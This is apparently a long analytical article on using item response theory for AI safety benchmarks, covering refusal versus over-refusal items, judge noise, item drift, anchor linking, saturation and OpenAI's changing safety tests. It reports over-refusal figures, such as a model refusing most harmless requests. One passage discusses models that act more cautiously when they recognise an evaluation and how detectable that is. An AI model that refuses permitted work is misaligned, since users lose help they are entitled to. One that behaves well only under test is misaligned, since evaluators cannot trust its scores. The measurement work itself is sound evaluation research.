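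Suppose a benchmark pools both kinds of item, and strictness is the only trait that matters. A strict model has a strictness of 2, a moderate one 0 and a permissive one −2. All items have a discrimination of 1.5, and difficulty is −1 for easy items and 1 for hard ones. On harmless items, a model's ability is its strictness with the sign reversed.

| Pass rate | Strict | Moderate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
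| Easy harmful requests | 99% | 82% | 18% |
| Easy harmless requests | 18% | 82% | 99% |
| **Easy tier, pooled** | **59%** | **82%** | **59%** |
| Hard harmful requests | 82% | 18% | 1% |
| Hard harmless requests | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| **Hard tier, pooled** | **41%** | **18%** | **41%** |

The moderate model comes first on the easy tier and last on the hard one. Only a model that refuses nearly everything or almost nothing can pass many of the hard items, and it passes one half of the tier by failing the other. The pooled hard score also does not distinguish between these two kinds of model. A benchmark builder can avoid both problems by reporting scores for harmful and harmless requests separately within each tier.

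Fitting a single two-parameter model to the pooled items would not solve this. Items that strict models fail more often would need a negative discrimination, but the priors in Spagliardi's and Fonseca Rivera's studies allow only positive values. If most items were harmful requests, the estimated discrimination of the harmless ones would probably be close to zero. An item-selection rule would then discard them as uninformative, and the shortened benchmark would test only refusal.

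Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show the same cancellation in real benchmark averages. When they averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard first, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is more consistent because it measures only strictness. It also rewards over-refusal, so it should not be read as a safety score.

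A correlation of −0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained, so real models do not all fall on one line from strict to permissive. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of refusal behaviour, reports that over-refusal and harmful compliance do not trade off in any predictable way. The strong negative correlation may partly reflect how OR-Bench's builders chose its hard prompts.

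Testing too few models can also produce apparent trade-offs. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks for AI agents, two measures had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. A chance result like this is much less likely with Fonseca Rivera's 134 models, though many belong to the same families and so are not fully independent.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a curve which only rises is the wrong shape for tendencies, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. They multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, so that the chance of success peaks inside an ideal band:

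P(pass) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band. If b₂ is extremely high, the falling curve has no effect, leaving the ordinary model. The tests covered tendencies such as risk aversion, not refusal. The approach suits tasks in which an answer can be too cautious or too reckless. For a single request that a model should refuse, more strictness can only help, so the ordinary curve is adequate.

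### More than one trait inside a benchmark

A single benchmark can also measure separate traits. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) describes a multidimensional version of IRT, in which a model has several abilities and each item can depend on more than one of them. Ai2 fitted it to 100 openly available models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The fit produced two dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning.

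WildJailbreak, one of the 16, contains 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into helping, and 250 harmless prompts that check for over-refusal. The harmful prompts align with the safety dimension, while the harmless ones align more with general reasoning. If every item counts equally, a model that refuses everything scores 89%, so the overall score depends very little on how a model treats harmless requests.

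XSTest has a more even mix of harmful and harmless requests, and its scores are about as closely related to reasoning as to safety. Scores on BBQ, a social bias test that many suites count as a safety benchmark, correlate at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model may get it wrong because it confused the two. A hard tier built from such questions could consist mainly of hard reading problems.

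Scores on Ai2's harmless items tend to rise with a model's reasoning ability, while scores on the harmless items in OR-Bench-Hard tend to fall as models get stricter. Both findings can be right, because a weak model may refuse a harmless request that it misunderstands, while a strong model may refuse one because its developer trained it to be cautious. OR-Bench's builders kept prompts that large, capable models refused, which favours refusals caused by caution. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and the balance may be different for newer ones.

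HarmBench has a similar problem within its set of harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues compared statistical models with one ability to models with three, one each for direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the answers and used the models to predict them. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual results was about 63% for the two-parameter model with one ability and about 77% for the version with three.

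Adding a minimum pass probability for each item closed part of that gap by raising the single-ability figure to about 72%, though three abilities still predicted better than one. Such a minimum allows for lucky guesses on an exam, but on a refusal test it may allow for a lenient judge who sometimes passes a harmful answer, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest for HarmBench.

### Severity, judges and small samples

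All of these fits use only pass-or-fail results, so they discard severity. The results for four of Spagliardi's six benchmarks, including HarmBench, come from HELM Safety. For HarmBench, two language models grade each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues count it as a pass only if both give full marks. A response with one slightly unwise sentence therefore fails just as working instructions for a weapon would. The fitted difficulty reflects how often models fall short of full marks, so an item can be rated hard because of many small lapses. Some versions of IRT keep all five grades, but they need more parameters, which are harder to estimate from so few models.

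The judge's errors directly affect the fit. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of good responses, a nearly perfect model gets about ten false failures in 1,000, far more than the single failure recorded for the top model on Anthropic Red Team. For TruthfulQA, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a judge that compares each response with reference answers and applies a cutoff. When they tested the same models again, the typical model's results changed on 25% of the items, compared with 2.8% with Do-Not-Answer's judge. An item whose results change often will look like a poor measure of the trait, even if the prompt is good.

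Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of prompts. Across their five benchmarks and 13 models, the median standard deviation in the rate of unsafe responses was 0.155 when they changed the scoring method and 0.099 when they changed the prompts. They call this result suggestive because they had so few models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but some in the middle shifted a lot, and one model trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks. Difficulty tiers fitted with one judge may therefore be ordered differently under another.

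Having too few models can make difficulty estimates unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The methods that can handle very large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item values when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut cites their finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item values well. Exam designers often have thousands of test-takers, but two of Spagliardi's benchmarks had 29 models each. The Anthropic Red Team abilities also fit the assumed bell curve poorly, since nearly all of them are far above zero.

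Analysts can check their own case by simulating answers from their fitted model, refitting it to those answers, and checking whether they recover the original values, as Bulut did. Benchmark builders who publish fitted difficulty tiers should give the standard error of each item's difficulty and leave items near a tier boundary unassigned. Testing whether the factor names are accurate requires new data. If "refusal strictness" is a real trait, an AI model's estimated strictness on these benchmarks should predict how often it refuses requests outside them when a different judge scores the answers.

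## Whether difficulty set on past models holds for new ones

Benchmark builders can only set difficulty levels using existing models, but people keep applying those levels to models released years later, as they have with RealToxicityPrompts. Adaptive tests depend on old levels even more directly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fits each item's difficulty and discrimination on one group of models, then uses those values to estimate a new model's ability. If the values are wrong for the new model, the estimate will be wrong too.

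### General shifts and item drift

This practice assumes *invariance*, which means that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same whichever group of models is used to estimate them, apart from the scale's zero point and unit, which each fit sets by convention. On a common scale, an item that is one unit harder than another for the models of 2023 must also be one unit harder for the models of 2026, so the order of the items stays the same. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, rely on this property in the Rasch model, a simpler form of IRT in which all items have the same discrimination. Rasch difficulties estimated from different suitable groups of models should differ only by a constant shift.

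Pass rates can change without violating invariance. If new models are safer and every item becomes easier for them by the same amount, the scale accounts for this *general shift* by assigning them higher abilities. *Item drift* occurs when some items become easier or harder relative to the rest. Only drift makes the scale invalid, because the old difficulties no longer match the items' relative difficulty for the new models.

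### An example with five anchor items

Anchor items are items that both the old and the new models answer. Suppose a benchmark builder has five of them, with difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 when estimated on the old models. The new models are 1.5 units safer on average than the old ones, with the same spread. The builder then re-estimates the items' difficulties using only the new models.

| Item | Old difficulty | Expected in new fit | Actual in new fit | Actual, on old scale | Drift |
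|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

Each fit sets the average ability of its own models to zero, so safer models make the items look easier. The difficulty estimates for four items each fell by 1.5. The fifth stayed at 3.0, so it became 1.5 units harder relative to the others.

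Suppose the builder had defined the "hard" tier as every item with a difficulty above 1, which was items 4 and 5. In the new fit, only item 5 is above 1. The cutoff has to move with the scale, to −0.5, for the tier to contain both items again. Even then, the drift has made the tier harder. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the average old model passed about 8% of the tier. The average new model passes 21%, but would have passed 28% without the drift.

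The five items are in the same order in both fits, so the rank correlation is 1, and a builder who checks only the order would miss this drift. Using the average change in difficulty, −1.2, would also be wrong, because it would make every new model look 0.3 units less safe than it is. The median change, −1.5, is correct here.

The same numbers could also arise if the new models are no safer than the old ones but their developers trained them on items 1 to 4. Those four items would then have drifted, and only item 5 would still measure what it used to. Both explanations produce the same difficulties in the new fit, so no calculation on these five items can distinguish them. Using the median means assuming that most anchor items did not drift.

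### How well difficulty has carried over so far

Researchers who have fitted these models disagree about whether difficulty is intrinsic to an item. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their item parameters are specific to the AI models they evaluated, not intrinsic to the items. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) concludes that its fit "captures intrinsic aspects of question difficulty".

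Researchers She and Lin studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose developers repeatedly tested it on the same 519 questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from 287 runs, then picked 200 questions spread across the difficulty range to predict the score on all 519. The average error was 1.40 percentage points on later runs of the same agent. Without recalibration, the error was 1.47 points on 299 runs of five other families of agents with different tools and models, compared with 1.86 for 200 random questions.

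This is good evidence that a broad ordering from easy to hard can survive moderate changes to a system. It is weaker evidence about any single question, because a score averages over many questions, and changes in their difficulty partly cancel when some become easier and others harder. The original agent's runs also covered only 52 days, and the questions tested ability, so the right answers did not depend on a developer's policy about what to refuse.

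To test whether the difficulty of safety items depends on the models used to estimate it, Wang and colleagues had nine openly available models attempt each item 40 times, then removed one model at a time and estimated the difficulties again. The order of the items barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.992 for harmful requests and 0.978 for over-refusal. A typical item's difficulty changed by about 0.1 units, but one in 20 changed by more than 0.44 units on harmful requests and 0.34 on over-refusal. Across the four categories tested, the typical change was 2.5 to 3.6 times what random variation alone would produce, so the choice of models affected the difficulties. Removing one of nine models is a milder test than replacing all nine with their successors.

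The split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is less reassuring, because the items that were most discriminating in one half of the models lost much of their discrimination in the other half. The researchers split the models at random, so both halves included old and new models. The losses therefore mostly reflect the small number of models, and drift between generations would add to them. The researchers also caution that their shortened tests may not stay informative for future models.

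An item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones, seems to carry over less well than its difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted each language separately. Between pairs of languages, the average rank correlation was about 0.48 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. Translation changes the items rather than the models, so this is only an analogy for testing new models. Still, a builder who wants a short test to last should probably choose items that cover a range of difficulties and be wary of the few that separated the old models most sharply.

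Stewart and colleagues looked for *differential item functioning*, the psychometric term for an item behaving differently in two groups of equal ability. Drift is the same problem between groups from different dates. On HarmBench, closed models passed 78% of the items on average and open ones 51%, but the researchers flagged no items when they compared models of similar ability, which is the pattern a general shift would produce. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, matched in the same way, differed on 13 of the 398 items.

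The number of items that appeared to drift fell from 13 to one when the researchers matched the models separately on each of HarmBench's three types of request. If one company's models are relatively better at one type, matching on a single ability score will make items of that type appear to drift. However, the separate scores come from the same items, so matching on them can hide real differences between the companies. The groups were also small, with 21 and 11 models, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

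None of these studies estimated the difficulty of the same safety items separately on an older and a newer generation of models, which would be the most direct check of whether difficulty holds.

### Why items drift

Training a model on a benchmark's items makes those items easier for it without doing the same for unpublished items that were equally hard. Developers may do this on purpose, or the items may be in text they collected from the web. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, treat this contamination as a routine drawback of item response theory (IRT), since builders have to keep replacing contaminated questions and recalibrating the bank. Training on a *type* of item is harder to notice. If a developer trains a model to refuse thousands of role-play attacks, every role-play item may become easier while requests disguised as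 academic questions stay as hard as before.

Training can also unintentionally change which questions are hard for a model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two variants of Mistral 7B whose names indicate different methods in the last stage of training. Their scores were close, at 109 and 113 correct out of 250 questions about humorous edits to names, but different questions were hard for each. One did better when the correct option was A, and the other when it was C.

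Extended reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length before answering, seems to help much more with some kinds of items than with others. Wang and colleagues scored Microsoft's phi-4 and a reasoning version of it on four separate scales. The reasoning version was 1.8 units better at standing by a correct answer when a user pushed back and 1.2 units better at following detailed instructions, but 0.4 units worse at refusing harmful requests and 0.9 units worse at answering harmless ones. If a benchmark builder had put all these items on one difficulty scale, reasoning would have made some of them appear harder and others easier. The two models also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain all of these differences.

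Results on harmful requests also suggest that difficulty can shift unevenly between models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 315 harmful requests in ten languages. The Grok models without extended reasoning gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English requests and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. For the reasoning versions, the rates calculated from the published averages are about 8.6% and 5.8%. On the logistic scale, the English requests became about 1.8 units easier to answer safely, and the Bengali ones about 1.3.

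A change in refusal policy affects the difficulty of only the items it covers. For example, Anthropic's biology filters could make harmful biology requests easier to pass and harmless ones harder, without affecting questions about fraud. Stewart and colleagues found two cybercrime items on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differed even after being matched on cybercrime alone. A difference in policy is a plausible reason, though the data can't confirm it. Policies can also change what counts as a good answer. OpenAI now trains models to give safe partial help instead of some flat refusals, which a benchmark that passes only refusals would count as a failure.

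New judges cause drift because a stricter standard affects some items more than others. It makes little difference to requests that models either refuse outright or answer in full, but requests that tend to draw vague, partial help become harder. Builders can separate this from real change by saving the old responses and regrading them with the new judge.

A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one hosted model's answers to TruthfulQA twice, two months apart. The results differed on 33.6% of the items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. A benchmark builder who used that model to link an old difficulty scale to a new one would have mistaken the change in the model for a change in the items' difficulty.

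Models that recognise a test may behave more cautiously than they do in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models, before giving them 196 HarmBench items, that they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, the models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units. This looks like a general shift, and it would appear on a benchmark as a large improvement in safety. A check for answer patterns that contradict the difficulty order flagged only 35% of these runs, at a setting that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

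When the instruction applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, ability rose by just 0.24 to 0.35 units. The affected items became easier relative to the others, and the same check caught at least 90% of the runs. So test recognition that makes a model uniformly cautious distorts a safety score most and is the hardest to detect from the pattern of answers. The researchers caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs by comparing each model's ability with its earlier estimate, but a newly released model has no earlier estimate. Comparing it with its predecessor would not help much, because real progress would look the same. These models were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

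### Linking an old scale to a new one

Exam designers have long had to compare students who took different exams in different years. They usually link the scales through anchor items, which are questions that both groups answered, and the same method works for models.

1. Give the anchor items to the new models along with any new items.
2. Fit the new results and find the typical change in the anchors' difficulties.
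3. Set aside any anchor whose change differs from the typical one by more than chance would explain, and calculate the typical change again.
4. Use that change to convert the new items and models to the old scale.

Zhang and colleagues built the distinction between shift and drift into the model itself. Their groups are languages, and the probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

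P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

Here α is the request's discrimination, θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts for how that model does in the language. The request's difficulty has three parts: β is its difficulty in English, γ is the general shift for the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of that request in that language. If we replaced languages with generations of models, γ would be the general shift between generations and τ would be the drift of each request.

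To separate γ from τ, the researchers used the 40 requests whose behaviour changed least between English and the other languages as anchors. They assumed that τ was close to, but not exactly, zero for these requests. The fitted model could still predict responses fairly well in a language it had not seen. Given a randomly chosen safe response and a randomly chosen unsafe one, it gave the safe one the higher probability about 88% of the time, compared with 94% when it had data from every language. A good part of the difficulty therefore carries over between groups.

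The extra difficulties also helped the researchers find faulty items. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, but some of the requests with the most extreme values were badly mistranslated. A benchmark builder who finds an item whose difficulty has drifted a lot should read it, and some models' answers to it, before deciding what to do.

Builders should exclude items that drift when they calculate the shift, but keep them in the test and report them separately, because the drift may reflect something the test is meant to measure. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 questions from American school tests and found that many words associated with differential functioning came from minor topics that the designers had meant to include. In a safety benchmark, the items that became harder may be about a topic where new models have got worse,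 which the benchmark should detect.

### When every anchor item reaches the ceiling

Linking needs anchors that some of the new models still fail. Suppose 20 new models each pass all five anchors in the earlier example, at their old difficulties and with discriminations of 1. The chance of this result is about 56% if the models all have an ability of 7, and 97% if they all have an ability of 10. The results show that the new models are much safer than the old ones on these items, but abilities of 7, 10 and 20 all fit the results well. The ability estimate therefore depends mostly on the prior.

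Drift in an item's difficulty also becomes undetectable when models' ability far exceeds it. Models with an ability of 7 pass an item more than 99.99% of the time both before and after its difficulty falls from −3 to −5.

Wang and colleagues encountered an early version of this problem. They tested five models from families not used to set the scale, and three of them were better at refusing harmful requests than any of the nine reference models. They then used a search program to write about 50 new items for each of these models, and aimed for items the model would pass half the time. The reference models also attempted the new items. Their abilities were already known, so the researchers could place the items on the old scale.

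Old models with downloadable weights can be tested on new items, which is an advantage over school testing, where people who sat an exam 20 years ago can't come back to try this year's questions. But the old models fail nearly all of the items that are hard enough for the new ones. The strongest new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of 3.60, while the best of the old reference models had 1.05. On an item of difficulty 3.3, that reference model would pass about four of its 40 attempts and the weakest would pass fewer than one, so the item's estimated difficulty would depend on a handful of lucky passes.

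With the new items included, Falcon's estimate fell from 3.60 to 3.28. The reported standard error was only 0.03, but it leaves out any error in the item difficulties. The margin of error should also include the uncertainty in the link, which was probably several times larger than 0.03.

Models of intermediate ability make better links. A builder can connect the 2023 models to those of 2024 through one set of anchors, then connect the 2024 models to those of 2025 through a harder set. Each link adds error, so four independent links, each with a standard error of 0.2, give a combined standard error of 0.4. The harder items also have to measure the same trait as the old ones. If the old anchors were blunt requests and the new ones are long conversations, scores reported on a single scale may measure different traits.

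### Whether difficulty belongs to the item

If difficulty is a stable property of a question, an old scale needs only maintenance. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any material change to an agent's models, prompts or tools, or when results on individual questions keep shifting. They also recommend running the full benchmark from time to time to check the short version. If difficulty instead depends on which models were tested and when, "hard" means only "hard for the models we tried", and questions need new labels for each new group of models. Truong and colleagues' description combines elements of both views. They interpret a question's difficulty as the share of a chosen population that would fail it, but use IRT so that a model's measured ability doesn't depend on which questions it happens to get.

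The evidence supports the maintenance view best for tests of ability, over periods of months, and for scores that average over many items. Difficulty is more likely to drift in behaviour tests. A developer can make a harmful request easy to refuse in a single round of training, and has a strong incentive to do so if the request appears in a well-known benchmark, whereas a hard mathematics problem stays hard until models get better at mathematics. It is therefore safer to treat difficulty tiers for refusal and over-refusal items as describing particular models at a particular time.

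Benchmark builders should publish the date of the fit and the list of models beside every difficulty tier, and keep some anchor items private so nobody can train on them. If models improve less on the private anchors than on the public ones, training on the benchmark is a likely reason. If a large share of the anchors drift in different directions, the builder can't calculate a typical change and should start a new scale instead of extending the old one.

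## Saturated benchmarks and claims of progress

Developers usually switch to a harder benchmark when their leading models pass nearly every item on the old one. The new benchmark shows differences between models again, but every model scores lower on it. One company's safety scores may therefore rise, fall and rise again over two years, even if each model is a little safer than the last.

### How to measure saturation

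Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are tied well below that score, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and it may still separate better models later.

Their saturation index, S, compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

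S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. Equal scores give an index of 1, and a gap of twice the standard error gives about 0.02. The paper calls an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. The index is high whenever the gap is small compared with the standard error, even if the scores are well below 100%, so a high index doesn't mean models have mastered the task. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general ability, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

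The standard error for a benchmark with *n* items is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The usual formula divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead because a few benchmarks in their sample are enormous and would otherwise seem unsaturated due to size alone. Suppose the best model passes 990 of 1,000 refusal items and the fifth-best passes 970. Chance would produce this gap less than once in 500 tries, but their index is 0.72, which counts as high saturation. With the usual formula, it would be almost zero.

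Of the 60 widely used text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. When the researchers switched to the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, but their order from least to most saturated barely changed (rank correlation 0.92). The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the count of 29.

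Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included other properties, such as language and answer format. The link with size partly results from how the index is calculated, since a larger test lowers the index even when the scores stay the same.

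Only one of the study's 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench, was built mainly to test whether models refuse harmful requests. TruthfulQA is a second safety benchmark if truthfulness counts as safety. Its index was 0.55, or moderate, because its top five models were spread over 6.7 points. The figure of 29 in 60 is therefore almost no evidence about how many safety benchmarks are saturated.

### Two readings of a near-perfect refusal score

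Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be a good sign. If a benchmark is valid and the top models pass nearly every item, those models may have mastered the task. But a near-perfect score on a refusal benchmark can also mean that the items no longer expose failures that still occur.

A model can answer every item in an old test safely without having solved the problem those items represent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the model's scores on an old set of harmful requests and on a harder set of longer conversations. On the old set, the model gave no unsafe responses in six of the eight categories. On the harder set, it scored 0.854 for sexual content involving minors and 0.826 for non-violent crime, down from 1.000 in both categories.

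A developer can find out which reading is right by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty, preferably with authors who haven't seen the old ones. If the model still passes nearly all of them, it has probably learned to handle that kind of request. If its score drops, it has learned something narrower.

Evaluators can also run the benchmark on a model known to be less safe, such as an old model or a copy whose safety training the developer has removed. If that model fails many items, the benchmark can still detect a serious decline in safety. If it passes nearly every item, either the items are too easy or the judge is too lenient, and a good score is very weak evidence of safety.

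The developer also needs results on harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 responded safely to 99% of harmful requests that combined text with an image, compared with 96% for the earlier reasoning model o1. But GPT-4.5 complied with only 31% of the harmless requests in that test, while o1 complied with 96%. GPT-4.5's near-perfect safety score seems to result in large part from refusing almost everything that looked risky.

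A model with a perfect benchmark score can still fail. If a model passes all 520 items in AdvBench, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as about 0.6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, or nearly 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. A few days after publishing its Astra system card, OpenAI added a related warning about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

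### How OpenAI's tests changed

OpenAI has replaced its safety tests several times since early 2025, and readers can trace the scores through its system cards. In February 2025 it reported results on a "Challenging" set of harmful requests alongside its Standard set, to measure further progress. By July it was introducing Production Benchmarks, based on difficult conversations from real use. It called the Standard set "relatively saturated" and said it would soon stop publishing it. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its own harder prompts.

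| Date | Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Challenging set added | GPT-4o scores 0.98 on the Standard set and 0.83 on the Challenging set |
| July 2025 | Production Benchmarks introduced | ChatGPT agent averages 0.998 across the Standard categories and 0.90 across the new ones |
| December 2025 | Items that all models passed removed from the jailbreak test | Every model that failed any item scores lower |
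| March 2026 | New jailbreak test with longer conversations | Scores use a new measure |
| July 2026 | "Hate" and "harassment" merged | Neither category's earlier scores continue |

GPT-4.5's 0.99 from February and the agent's 0.90 from July come from different tests, so comparing them would wrongly suggest a sharp decline in safety. On the Standard set, the agent did at least as well as GPT-4.5. OpenAI made this clear by running the agent on both sets, which is the best way to replace a test. Results for several models on both sets would have been better still, because the drop between sets can vary by model. GPT-4o scored 15 points lower on the Challenging set than on the Standard set, while o1 scored only 7 points lower.

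The jailbreak test changed but kept its name. StrongREJECT is an academic benchmark that wraps harmful requests in known jailbreaks. In February 2025, OpenAI scored each model against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that worked best on each request, and GPT-4o got 0.37. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports scores between 0.937 and 0.981 for GPT-4o on a test also called StrongREJECT. By then, OpenAI was inserting jailbreaks into its own prompts and counting the share of responses that were safe. OpenAI may also have updated GPT-4o in the meantime, but the new scoring much more likely explains most of the jump.

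By December those scores were so high that OpenAI removed every example on which all its models, including GPT-4o, had been consistently safe. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the test was "otherwise highly saturated". Removing such items spreads the scores out but adds no information about the models already tested. If one model fails 5 of 1,000 items and another fails 10, their scores are 99.5% and 99%. Removing 900 items that both models pass changes the scores to 95% and 90%, although the evidence is still 5 failures against 10. The shorter test also can't show whether a new model fails any of the 900 deleted items.

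OpenAI then dropped the StrongREJECT-based test before releasing GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the replacement test uses attackers who adapt and escalate over several messages, and reports the model's worst-case success rate. A worst-case rate can be much lower than an average rate for the same model and attacks. For example, a model that independently resists each of ten attack strategies 95% of the time has an average rate of 95%, but it resists all ten only about 60% of the time.

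GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking on both jailbreak tests, which is some evidence that the tests measure related things. But two models are too few to convert scores from one test to the other. In July 2026 OpenAI also said that it was still changing the new test's structure and that readers should treat the results as directional.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that scores from outside its main table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with those inside it, because policies, judges and datasets change. In his commentary *GPT-5.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the card's measurements are incompatible with those in past cards, which makes it harder to judge whether a given score is good. OpenAI retests several older models for each card, so readers can still compare models within a card. They can also link these comparisons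 from one card to the next, but errors build up with every link.

Adding a test disrupts comparisons with earlier results less than replacing one does. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept its challenging prompts and added separate tests of how the model behaves with users under 18.

### HealthBench and the noise ceiling

A benchmark can stop being useful long before models reach 100%. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own grading criteria. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it believes the benchmark is "approaching a noise ceiling" for leading models. A noise ceiling is the level at which errors and disagreements in the grading hide any further improvement.

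The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100, adjusted for the length of the responses.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.7 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 |

HealthBench scores have hardly moved from the fifties since GPT-5, while scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer test of clinicians' questions, have risen by 14 points. OpenAI attributes the flat scores to the benchmark, rather than to a stall in the models' health advice, because gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. This is good evidence, although the models may also have improved more at helping clinicians than at advising patients.

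Scores are as flat on the hard tier as on the full benchmark. Harder items help when models pass nearly everything, but not when the problem is the grading. They may make grading less reliable if experts disagree more about difficult cases.

OpenAI also changed how it ran HealthBench and recomputed the older scores. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 in its own card in March 2026, but a month later OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) listed it at 55.7, or 54.0 after the new adjustment for length. GPT-5.4's average response had shrunk from 3,311 characters to 2,275, so it had evidently answered the questions again under different conditions. Comparing GPT-5.5's 56.5 with the March figure would show a drop of six points instead of a gain of 2.5 over the adjusted score.

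### Why a score on a hard tier rises

A developer might report that its new model scores 85% on a hard set of harmful requests, up from 75% for the previous model. The new model may be safer, but there are at least four other possible explanations, and each can be checked.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safer | Test both models on new harmful and harmless items, with one judge | The gain remains and the new model refuses no more harmless requests |
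| Regression after selection | Rerun the models whose failures were used to choose the items, and test both models on items chosen without them | The old model also improves, or the gap shrinks on the other items |
| Training on the tier | Use private or newly written items of similar difficulty | The gain is much smaller on these items |
| More refusal across the board | Test harmless requests that look risky | The new model refuses more of them |
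| Changed judge | Grade both models' saved responses with the old judge and the new one | The gap depends on the judge |

In early 2025, OpenAI built a set of adversarial prompts using only o3-mini. On that set, o3-mini responded safely 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. OpenAI said this was "not unexpected", given how it had made the set. A successor to o3-mini that scored 50% would have looked almost twice as safe while only matching GPT-4o. A model doesn't always score poorly on a set built for it, though. OpenAI made another set for its deep research system, and the system's score of 67% was almost the best.

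The same question arises with Production Benchmarks, since OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. When OpenAI introduced them, the new ChatGPT agent outscored the older o3 in all 11 categories. If OpenAI chose items partly because o3 had failed them, some of that lead came from the selection. The two models scored similarly on the Standard set and the jailbreak test, but both were too close to the maximum for those results to show whether the agent was really better.

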